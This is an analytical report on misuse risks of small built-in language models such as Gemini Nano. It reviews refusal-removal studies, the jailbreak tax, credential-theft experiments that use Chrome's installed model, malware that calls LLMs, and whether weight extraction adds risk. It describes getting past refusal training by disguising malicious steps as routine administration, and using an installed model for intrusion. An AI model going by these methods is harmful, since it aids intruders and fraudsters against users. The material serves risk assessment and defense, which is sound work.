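A small model can do better when other software organises its work. *AVIATOR* (2025) tested models from the same Qwen family on a similar task. Dividing the task into several specialised steps raised the success rate at every size tested, including 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so part of the 3-billion-parameter model's poor result may come from having to do the whole task in one attempt. The user can also supply documents that the model was not trained on. A test of the knowledge stored in the weights, such as WMDP, does not measure the effect of either kind of help.

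In *AVIATOR*, a 32-billion-parameter model did about as well with its weights rounded to 4 bits as at full precision. At 2 bits it lost only 1.6 percentage points on one of the two sets of programs, but at 1 bit it failed almost completely. Rounding to 2 bits, as Apple does, therefore doesn't necessarily destroy an ability, though a model a tenth of that size may lose more.

The test Young cites comes from *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026), which used Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Unsafe compliance rose from 10 to 47 percent, while the security score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. The security score comes from 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and the compliance rate comes from ten different requests. Each of the three models answered those ten requests, so unsafe answers rose from 3 to 14 out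 of 30.

The original models refused only 17 percent of the defensive tasks, so removing refusals could not have raised the score on those tasks much. A random disturbance of the models' internal activity raised it to 0.47, so about a quarter of the small gain may be unrelated to refusals. David and Gervais also counted an answer as unsafe if it contained procedural language, without checking whether the procedure would work, so their result does not show that the unsafe answers were wrong. It does show that compliance can rise without a matching rise in skill at a different task.

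Training made a much bigger difference. David and Gervais trained adapters on 240 examples of defensive security work, which raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.87, while unsafe compliance reached only 13 percent. Some of this gain may come from learning the expected format, because a program scored the answers against a rubric. An adapted model passed two of four repair tasks with real software tests, and the original passed one.

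A small model can therefore become noticeably better at a narrow task. But someone has to provide good examples, and for a dangerous subject that person would already need much of the knowledge they hoped to get from the model.

Forcing a model to answer can also make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss as a fraction of the accuracy that the model had before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse:

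$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when forced to answer}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

To have answers they could check, researchers made models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. According to Young, accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent relative to the original score (by this measure, a fall from 80 to 60 correct answers in 100 is 25 percent). The loss comes from particular jailbreaks, and someone who holds the weights can avoid it by editing the model directly. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, direct editing never lowered a model's WMDP accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

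Small models aren't always the more willing ones either. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with their refusals intact and found that the share of unsafe answers mostly rose with size:

| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% |
| 4B | 8.6% |
| 12B | 15.6% |
| 27B | 14.5% |

The larger models often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer in full. In one example, a user wanted to pressure a colleague into taking the blame for the user's mistake. The 1-billion-parameter model refused, while the 27-billion-parameter model added a strong disclaimer and then explained how to do it. In the Qwen 2.5 family, by contrast, the smallest models complied most. How often a model refuses seems to depend more on its developer's training than on its size.

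### How quickly small models are improving

All the models in the toolkit's results date from 2024. There seems to be no public WMDP result for a model with 2 to 5 billion parameters released in 2025 or 2026. The Gemma 4 documentation is the obvious place to look for one, since Gemini Nano 4 is based on the two smallest versions of Gemma 4.

The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no scores for biological, chemical or cyber knowledge. It covers breaches of content rules, such as those on hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. The model card, a summary published with the weights, covers the same topics. Both state that models of every size produced few violations without any content filter, and far fewer than Gemma 3 and 3n. These results describe how the original models behave, so they don't show how much dangerous knowledge the models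 contain or what they would answer once someone had removed their refusals.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training text would limit what a model knows, even if someone edits the model later. The Gemma 4 documents describe filters for child sexual abuse material and for personal and other sensitive information, but they don't mention removing hazardous scientific material.

General science tests are a rough substitute for the missing scores. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate dangerous capabilities, groups WMDP as related earlier work with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google DeepMind published Gemma 4's scores on GPQA and other tests alongside those of the largest Gemma 3 model, released about a year earlier.

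| Test (scores in percent) | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (multi-step computer tasks) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 36.0 |

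In about a year, the smallest Gemma model, E2B, caught up with the previous generation's largest in graduate-level science and overtook it in mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind describes this as similar performance with a tenth of the parameters. This slightly overstates the reduction, because E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion in total, about a fifth as many as the older model. The other 2.8 billion are in large lookup tables, which take up storage but little computing time.

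The comparison also favours Gemma 4 because its models reasoned at length before answering each problem, while the model card marks the Gemma 3 scores as measured without this step. On a phone, such reasoning takes time and drains the battery. Google's compression for phones, which shrinks E2B from 4.6 gigabytes to 0.8, may also lower scores slightly, though Google DeepMind describes the effect on quality as minimal.

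Small models' knowledge has improved more slowly than their reasoning. On MMLU Pro, E2B is well behind the older 27-billion-parameter model, and only E4B, with 8 billion parameters in total, has passed it. One likely reason is that a model can learn to reason step by step without becoming larger, while each fact it remembers takes up space in its weights. WMDP mostly tests remembered facts, so small models' scores on it have probably risen since 2024, but less than their mathematics scores.

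Size was already an unreliable guide to dangerous knowledge in 2024, when Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model matched Llama's 3-billion one on the WMDP biology benchmark. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) still regard size as a useful rough measure. They argue against judging the risks of the ten most downloaded open text models as one group, because the largest were about 400 times the size of the smallest. A limit based only on parameter count would also quickly become outdated if a phone-sized model can match last year's 27-billion one in science.

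The small models remain far behind current larger ones. After the same correction for guessing used for WMDP, scores on the four-option GPQA test are about 25 percent for E2B, 45 percent for E4B and 79 percent for the 31-billion-parameter model. The small models do worst on multi-step computer tasks, which are closer to practical help than a quiz is. E2B succeeds at these 3 percent of the time.

### Fraud and other harms that need little expertise

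A fraudulent email has to be fluent and sound like a bank or an employer, but it doesn't require the model to answer a question correctly. Vendors built these models partly to rewrite messages in a different tone, and small models follow simple writing instructions nearly as well as large ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions on things like length and format, E2B scored 94.6 percent and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 98.9. But on GPQA Diamond, the same two models are 41 points apart. A low estimate of effective dangerous capability is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model would be to a fraudster.

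Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI to produce content for scams, fraud and blackmail. They consider these harms well documented but say systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited. Their review focuses on the most capable systems, so it is little help in estimating how often criminals use small models. It also covers non-consensual intimate images, which the text models discussed here can't produce.

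Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. No published experiment seems to have compared those written by a phone-sized model with those written by a larger one. A small model is probably good enough for a short message or a translation. Frauds that depend on weeks of conversation are harder because the model has to keep its story consistent. On a test of finding details in a very long text, E2B scored 19.1 percent and the 31-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 percent.

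A small model may not help fraudsters much, even if it writes well. At the average speed of the old MacBook Air in the apfel tests, one laptop could produce about 9,000 short texts a day, but fraudsters could already send one template to thousands of people. With a model, they could also vary the messages, tailor them to each recipient and write naturally in languages they don't speak. They would still need people's contact details, accounts to write from and a way to receive the money.

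Removing refusals probably matters less for fraud than for weapons. A request for a fake invoice reminder can look exactly like a request for a real one, and a model can't reliably tell them apart from the text alone. Many fraudsters could therefore get what they want from an unaltered model by leaving out their purpose.

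## Using the installed model on a compromised computer

Intruders often use programs that are already on a computer, such as the scripting tools administrators use for maintenance. Security specialists call this *living off the land*. It attracts less attention than installing known malware, because companies allow the programs their own staff need. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that six in ten of its detections in 2023 pointed to this method instead of traditional malware. The Russian hacking group Sandworm used it in 2022 to trip circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation, causing a power cut.

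A built-in model suits this approach well. Malware that uses a language model usually sends requests to a hosted one over the internet. This requires an account or access key, which the provider can cancel, and creates traffic that defenders can detect or block. An intruder could bring a model along instead, but a file of several gigabytes is hard to deliver unnoticed. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines the use of models small enough to travel inside the malware. If Chrome has already installed Gemini Nano, the intruder can use it without downloading a model, needing an account or contacting a model provider.

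### An earlier test with a model the user had installed

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated an attack using a model that the victim had installed. Their program searched the computer for language models, found one from Google's Gemma 3 family and had it write the program's missing parts. The finished program then deleted files from a dataset meant for training another model. Security software could not have recognised the harmful parts in the original file because they did not exist until Gemma wrote them.

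An intruder in this position can't choose the model. When Oesch and colleagues tested Gemma, it refused an openly malicious request but readily wrote the pieces of a harmful program once each piece was made to look like routine administration. This suggests that refusal training is a weak defence, although a disguise that works on one model may fail on another. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat it as a partial defence and advise companies to regard "uncensored" models on their computers as a security risk.

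Google supplies the same few variants of Chrome's model to everyone, so an attacker can practise on their own computer with the one a victim is likely to have.

### How well Gemini Nano did an intruder's work

In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested Chrome's model in this role. Fleshman works at the US Army Cyber Institute and Lucas at Nvidia. They assumed the attacker already controlled an ordinary user's account, perhaps after a phishing email. A script on the computer sent requests to the model through Chrome and carried out the actions the model chose.

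One useful job for an intruder is finding the files that contain passwords or access keys. Fleshman and Lucas gave the model 500 files of program code. Half contained real credentials, and the other half contained realistic decoys, such as placeholder passwords. The model flagged 93 percent of the files with real credentials, a share known as *recall*. Of all the files it flagged, 65 percent had real credentials, a share known as *precision*. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, an average that stays close to the lower figure when they differ widely:

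$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.93}{0.65 + 0.93} = 0.77$$

The model found about 232 of the 250 files with credentials and wrongly flagged about 125 of the 250 decoys. When the researchers replaced the decoys with ordinary program code, precision rose to 0.90 and F1 to 0.91.

The model is probably less useful to an intruder than the second score suggests, because credentials are rare on a real computer. Suppose that 20 files out of 10,000 contain them. If the second test was also evenly balanced, the model wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the ordinary files. At that rate, it would find 19 of the 20 files but also flag about 1,000 ordinary ones. Checking all 10,000 would take almost four hours with a graphics chip, at 1.4 seconds per request, or about ten hours without one. Fleshman and Lucas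 don't compare the model with a conventional search program, which can look for typical patterns of keys and passwords much faster. A language model should do better where there is no fixed pattern, such as when someone mentions a password in a letter, but the test used program code.

The other results varied a good deal by task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the kind of credential in a file | F1 0.68 |
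| Detecting any personal data in an email | F1 0.92 |
| Detecting sensitive data, such as financial details | F1 0.74 |
| Naming the kind of personal data | F1 0.68 |
| Sorting photographs into ten classes | 98% of 250 correct |
| Calling the one function on offer correctly | 90% of 400 |
| Choosing the right function from several and calling it | 92% of 200 |
| Calling nothing when no function fits | 75% of 240 |

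The 0.92 for emails is less impressive than it looks. Most emails contain at least a name, so a program that flagged every message might also score well. The answers counted as correct for the emails also came from another small language model, so the scores partly measure how much the two models agree.

The last three rows show results for tool calls, which a model needs to act on a computer. The model got 86 percent right overall. It did worst on requests that no function could satisfy, inventing a plausible call a quarter of the time. An intruder's script that ran such calls could waste time or alert the user.

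### A staged theft

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these skills in one staged operation. A picture of a desk showed a password on a sticky note. The model had to read the password, use it to unlock an encrypted archive, find which of the five files inside contained a private key, and copy that file to a folder where an intruder could collect it. The picture was artificial, and nothing left the computer.

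Given only a general instruction to recover any credentials, the model succeeded in 60 percent of trials. It carried out individual steps reliably but repeated some of them needlessly, and it sometimes failed to recognise credentials it had found. With a written plan of four steps, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials, or 82 percent. In two of the nine failures, it copied a to-do list instead of the file with the key. In the other seven, it misread the password at first and ran out of permitted steps before finishing.

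The operation takes up to nine tool calls. If each had a 90 percent chance of success and a single error made the whole operation fail, the model would succeed only 39 percent of the time. It did much better, partly because it could try again after a mistake. A wrong password fails at once, whereas someone following a small model's advice in a laboratory might not notice a wrong answer until much later.

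Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model doesn't plan reliably but can reliably carry out somebody else's plan. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The plan already specified that the password was on a note on the desk and that the archive held the key. A real intruder would rarely know this in advance, and if they did, the model would have little left to work out. The script also supplied a running checklist of finished steps along with the plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much the plan itself helped. With 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 69 and 90 percent.

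These results all come from one laptop and one invented scenario. The model can process only 9,216 tokens at once, which would make a longer operation harder. In early tests, it also often gave the wrong positions for buttons in a screenshot, with high stated confidence.

The experiment showed that an intruder does not need to extract the model or remove its refusals. The weights stayed on the victim's computer, and Chrome ran them. None of the nine failures was a refusal. This is unsurprising, since people also ask assistants to read notes, open archives and copy files for good reasons. The work also required none of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests, because the valuable information was in the victim's files.

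The method will probably become more useful as models improve. Google has good reason to make Gemini Nano better at reading documents and acting on their contents, and an intruder would benefit from each improvement without extra work.

### Google's position

On 10 November 2026, Fleshman reported to Google that software can bypass the check meant to require a person's action before the model downloads. Google marked the report "Won't Fix". That decision follows from Chrome's *threat model*, the list of attackers its developers try to defend against. Chrome's security documentation, which Fleshman and Lucas quote, excludes malicious code already running under the user's account because such code "can do anything you can do".

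Google's argument is good because an intruder in that position can already open the user's files and watch the screen. The model can't reach anything the intruder couldn't, and only speeds up the search. Fleshman and Lucas reply that the policy makes Chrome more attractive to intruders, who can expect Google to leave such weaknesses open. The two positions are compatible, since Chrome may be unable to keep an intruder away from the model, and the model may still save the intruder time.

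Fleshman and Lucas suggest three changes that would not require Google to alter its threat model. Chrome could report to a company's administrators which websites use the model and how often. It could display a sign when the model is running, as it does for the camera and microphone. It could also tie each downloaded model to one browser profile, so that a copy would not work in another. A visible sign would also help against intrusive websites. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by TrendAI, reports that any site with a secure connection can run the installed model without the user's permission, a visible sign or a limit on requests. Tying the model to a profile would achieve less, because an intruder could download it again, though this would take time and create network traffic that defenders might notice.

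### What a company can do

Companies can control Chrome on their computers through *enterprise policies*, settings that an administrator applies to every machine. Fleshman and Lucas tested four that affect the model. One switches off all of Chrome's built-in AI interfaces, even in a newly created profile. Another prevents Chrome from downloading the model and deletes any installed copy. Both stopped the intruder's script completely. The other two restrict Chrome's developer tools and blocked only one of the ways the researchers had reached the model.

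None of the four policies is active by default. The two that work also remove Chrome's own AI features and break any internal web application that depends on them. A company that doesn't use these features loses nothing by switching them off. Fleshman and Lucas advise companies that do use them to treat the model like a scripting tool, which is useful but needs monitoring. The policies cover only Chrome, so a company also has to decide what to do about the model in Windows.

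Watching for misuse is difficult because the model's work produces no network traffic. Fleshman and Lucas propose three warning signs:

- a script starts Chrome, instead of the user doing so
- Chrome then connects back to that script within the same computer
- model files appear in a browser profile that never downloaded them

They haven't checked these signs against a working company's records, and false alarms seem likely. Software testers routinely start Chrome from scripts, and Microlink's legitimate service, which copies the model between editions of Chrome, might trigger all three signs.

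Windows Defender also flagged a version of the script with more features, because its screen capture and mouse control resembled those of a known attack kit, but it missed the smaller script that carried out the staged theft. An intruder who only wants to sort documents needs even fewer unusual actions, so there is less to detect.

### Malware that calls language models

Criminals and government hackers have used language models inside malware since at least 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first case that Google saw in a live operation. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and a hosted model wrote the program's commands for collecting documents. The group's 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers PROMPTSPY, an Android program. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program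 that chooses its next action by a vote among up to four hosted models.

| Malware | Language model | Where the model ran | Known use in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | hosted, reached through Hugging Face | yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | hosted by Google | no, still in development |
| QUIETVAULT | AI command-line tools on the victim's computer | not stated | yes |
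| PromptLock | gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | locally, in software for open models | no, academic experiment |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | hosted by Google | not stated |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | hosted | none confirmed |

None of these programs used a built-in model. PromptLock did use a local model, but Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that researchers wrote the program for a study, and its model has at least five times as many parameters as Chrome's.

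QUIETVAULT is the closest real parallel to Fleshman and Lucas's experiment. It stole software developers' access tokens, then lived off the land by using AI tools it found on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. But such tools commonly send requests to a hosted model. If these did, the provider could in principle have seen the requests, although they would have come from the victim's account.

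PROMPTSPY ran on phones, some of which have an installed Gemini model, but it sent a description of the screen to the hosted model, which returned the taps and swipes to make. Its developers probably had good reasons not to use the installed model. Only recent high-end phones have Gemini Nano, and Android lets an app use it only while the app is open on the screen. Controlling other apps is also a harder task for a model than sorting files.

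Hosted models do expose attackers to the problems that a built-in model would avoid. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. But PROMPTSPY's operators could send it a new access key at any time, and PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys. CLOSEDQUORUM could keep working if one of its four providers cut it off, though the version in public circulation contained only placeholder keys. An attacker who can easily replace a key may prefer a much more capable hosted model to a small one that needs no key.

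Attackers also seem to choose cloud-based models on their own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed records of what attackers had typed into AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and found them using cloud-based models. But the records came from those tools, so they can't show how many attackers use local models instead. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports on malware that has Anthropic's hosted model rank a victim's assets by value, a task much like the sorting that Fleshman and Lucas gave to Gemini Nano. The malware can also skip the AI step, so its developers evidently regarded the model as a convenience.

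Malware of this kind is still uncommon. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 AI-related samples, only 12 of which had appeared on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a language model while running. Some only came with AI-themed bait, and others probably contained code written with a model's help. However, the records of protected computers end in June 2025, so the count misses anything more recent. Andy Piazza, the group's senior director of threat intelligence, judges in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* that attacks using malware that calls a model have not yet had a major impact, but he expects this to change.

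The lack of a known case involving a built-in model is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried to misuse one. Chrome opened its model to ordinary websites only in May 2026, so attackers have had little time. Defenders may also be looking for the wrong signs. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit that finds AI-related malware by searching for telltale text, such as the web addresses of model providers. Its examples for local models are the names of common programs and file formats for open models, and malware that called Gemini Nano through Chrome would not need to contain any of them.

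## What extraction adds when similar models are free to download

Judging how much danger extraction adds requires comparing the copied model with what the same person could have had anyway. Gemini Nano copied out of Chrome can write a fraudulent email or sort stolen files, but so can Gemma 4, which that person could download within minutes and with Google's permission.

*Marginal misuse capability* is what a model lets someone do for harm beyond what the best freely available alternative already allows. The term adapts an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much open-weight models add to the risk that society already faces from closed models and older technology, such as web search. For an extracted model, the published models are part of what people already have. A simple formula for one person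 and one harmful task is

$$m = \max(0,\ c_{\text{extracted}} - c_{\text{free}}).$$

Here $c$ measures how far a model gets that person, and $c_{\text{free}}$ is the highest $c$ among the models they can get and run without extraction. Effective dangerous capability is a crude stand-in for $c$. Suppose an extracted model scored 0.47 in biology, the same as the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama. The 8-billion version, which runs on a good laptop, scored 0.53, so $m$ is 0. If nobody had published anything better than the 1-billion version, which scored 0.33, $m$ would be 0.14.

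A model can be harmful even if it adds no risk beyond that of similar free models. If ten similar models are free, each adds no risk beyond the other nine, but together they may have added a lot. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover unforeseen dangers.

Their framework has six steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out part of this. In their own trial analyses, open models added little risk to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it. Open models added considerable risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could tune an open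 image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a laptop or even a phone. Even a small model can therefore add considerable risk if older tools did the job badly.

Judgements about the risks of open models quickly go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. By October 2026 researchers had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. This makes open models more worrying, but it also raises the standard that an extracted phone model would have to beat.

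The argument that extraction adds almost nothing has three premises: an equal or better model is free to download, its refusals are as easy to remove as the extracted model's, and it is easier to run and tune.

### Whether an equal or better model is free

Microsoft's Aion Instruct is itself free to download, and Gemini Nano 4 very probably has a similar free model, since it is based on Gemma 4. Someone who has moved an extracted model to their own computer also no longer needs one that fits on a phone, so the free alternatives include much larger models.

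The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry made one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

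| Ability | Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General | Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May | average of the best | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Separate cybersecurity skills | AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
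| Whole simulated cyberattacks | AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |

The longest of AISI's gaps comes from tests such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this gap weaker evidence than the skills tests because it comes from a smaller set of tests. When a model stalls partway, it is also unclear whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike a well-guarded company's. The gap has since held roughly steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks.

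An open model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable when closed models improve quickly. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers have tuned open models for the public questions.

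All the open models in the table need a server. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The phones that can run Apple's larger built-in model have 12 gigabytes of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. A three-month gap between server models therefore can't show whether the best free phone-sized model is as good as the best built-in one. No one seems to measure that regularly.

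Models that run on a gaming computer fall between the two. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Such a card can hold a model of around 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about ten times the size of a typical built-in model.

People can also rent access to a server model instead of owning the hardware. AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic. But another company then handles the requests and might notice misuse. A criminal who insists on working offline is limited to models their own computer can run, though even a laptop can run models several times the size of Gemini Nano.

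Apple's models are the best evidence that extraction can add something, because nobody has published their weights or a close relative. The case is weak for the 3-billion-parameter model, since open models of about that size scored about as well in 2025. It is stronger for the 20-billion-parameter model, which may be better than any open model that fits in a phone's working memory. Apple published graders' preferences between text answers for the smaller model but only speech results for the larger one, so outsiders can't tell how well the larger one would answer a dangerous question.

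On a computer, Apple's model would compete with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. At 4 bits per weight, Gemma takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. It also uses all its parameters for every token, while Apple's model uses at most 4 billion at a time. Apple's model is therefore unlikely to be more useful than Gemma to someone who extracts it.

### Whether its refusals are as easy to remove

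Someone who wants a popular open model without refusals may be able to download one that has already been altered. People have posted altered copies of Gemma 4 E4B, some of which answered every harmful request in DreamFast's tests. An extracted model can't comply more often than that.

Some larger open models barely refuse harmful requests even when unmodified. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that refusals barely interfered with its own tests, and considers refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

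This could change if developers of open models found a way to make refusals hard to remove without losing much general ability. An extracted model might then be easier to alter than an open one, because a vendor that expects its weights to stay hidden and relies on a separate filter has less reason to develop such a defence. But the tamper-resistant training that researchers have tested so far reduces general ability too much, and a new defence would protect only new models. As Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights once they are public. If a future Gemma resisted editing, today's Gemma 4 would still be on thousands of hard drives, and an extracted model would have to be clearly better than Gemma 4 to be worth the effort.

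### Whether it is easier to run and tune

An open model comes with its configuration, its documentation and usually a choice of working formats. Someone with an extracted copy of Gemini Nano has to work out much of this alone, unless somebody has already posted a working conversion of that version. According to McCullough, programmers can also use Gemma 4, Google's open model, as a coding assistant inside Android Studio, Google's program for writing apps, and can try its two smallest versions on a phone through the same system service that runs Nano.

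Vendors make their built-in models unusually efficient. McCullough says that Nano 4 is up to four times as fast as the previous version and uses up to 60 percent less battery. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model can run on a phone only because Apple's software keeps most of it in storage. But these advantages depend largely on the vendor's software and chips. Without that software, a copy of Apple's model at 4 bits per weight would need 10 gigabytes of working memory, too much for a phone with 12. To run it there, someone would also have to rebuild Apple's loading system.

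Fleshman and Lucas's experiment with Chrome showed why an intruder might prefer an installed model to a better one, since it requires no large download and no account. A model that the intruder has to download can't match this, even if it is free, because the advantage comes from the vendor having already put the model on the victim's computer. But the intruder gets this advantage by using the model in place, not by extracting it. The experiment is therefore a good argument that built-in models add to the danger, but not much of an argument that extraction does.

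Extraction is more troubling when the model itself is the target. An attacker might want to mislead the copies on other people's phones, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the model will summarise. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when many products depend on one model, a single weakness affects them all, and vendors have installed identical models on a very large number of devices. Someone who has the weights can study how the model reacts to an input in much more detail than someone who sees only its answers. Gemma 4 is probably a good enough substitute for Nano 4, but Apple's models have no substitute, so an extracted copy could help an attacker. How much it would help is unknown, and attackers can already test ideas on their own phones. Even so, this kind of attack is probably the most plausible way for extraction of a small model to add to the public's risk.

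### Four people who might want a copy

For a fraudster with a laptop who wants convincing messages in several languages, the best alternative to extraction is a published model, perhaps a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which writes at least as well as any model on a phone. The fraudster probably won't need to remove its refusals. Extraction would take days and yield a smaller model, so it would add nothing to the fraudster's capability for misuse.

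That doesn't settle how much language models in general help fraudsters. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters act against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also found that a 2023 study of AI-written phishing had not covered these defences. The filters' success doesn't depend on where the fraudster got the model, which is another reason to doubt that an extracted model would make a difference.

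An intruder on an office computer has more use for a built-in model but still gains nothing by extracting it. If Chrome has installed Gemini Nano, the intruder can use it there. If it hasn't, the intruder would have to deliver several gigabytes to the computer, whether the model was an extracted copy or Gemma. An intruder who can risk some network traffic would do better with a hosted model. The intruder doesn't need an extracted copy for practice either, since Chrome supplies the same model to everyone.

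The developer who wants free *inference* (running a model to get answers) means no harm, but is probably the person most tempted to extract a model. The installed model already answers without a fee on a customer's device, and Gemma 4 does the same on the developer's own server, apart from the cost of the machine. Paid inference can also be inexpensive. Most jobs would cost more than AISI's $1.19 for 100 million tokens, probably because a long test run processes the same text repeatedly and providers often charge less for repeated text. But a developer who could easily afford several times that rate has little reason to break a licence agreement.

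Only a competitor who wants to learn from the vendor's engineering gains something from extraction that free models don't offer. The weights of Apple's larger model would reveal how Apple divided the model's 20 billion parameters between those that are always active and those loaded on demand. Comparing Nano 4 with Gemma 4 would show what Google changed. These details could save a company building its own phone model months of experiments.

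Even so, the competitor would gain less than it might hope. The weights contain no usable record of the training data or of the attempts that failed. Apple has said that its larger model uses a technique called Instruction-Following Pruning, and its researchers have published a paper on it, so a competitor can learn the basic idea without copying the weights. Apple also built the model for its own chips, which a competitor doesn't have. A large company that copied the weights would risk a trade-secret lawsuit. The copying would mainly harm Apple or Google, and it wouldn't make anyone better at fraud or intrusion.

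### Whom hidden weights protect

This suggests that vendors who hide a small model's weights are mainly protecting their property. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4 but not those of Nano 4. If the two models have nearly the same abilities, criminals can get those abilities from Gemma, but hiding Nano's weights can still keep Google's tuning from competitors.

Researchers who work on hiding weights say much the same. They usually propose keeping part of the computation in a protected hardware compartment and disguising the weights before the faster ordinary processor works with them. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) say such schemes are meant to protect intellectual property, and they test five published ones by trying to rebuild the hidden models.

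They used four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters to sort texts or images into categories. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| The undisguised weights | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights (average over the five schemes) | 90.5% |
| No weights from the hidden model | 62.5% |

The disguise lowered the attacker's result by 0.6 percentage points. The rebuilt models therefore kept about 98 percent of the advantage that the real weights gave, since $(90.5 - 62.5)/(91.1 - 62.5) \approx 0.98$.

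These were research schemes and fairly small models. Sorting texts is also a much narrower task than answering any question a user might ask. The results do not show that any particular phone is vulnerable. The attack also relied on the public model from which the hidden one was tuned, so, like the attack Huang and colleagues describe, it is a more realistic threat to Nano 4 than to Apple's models.

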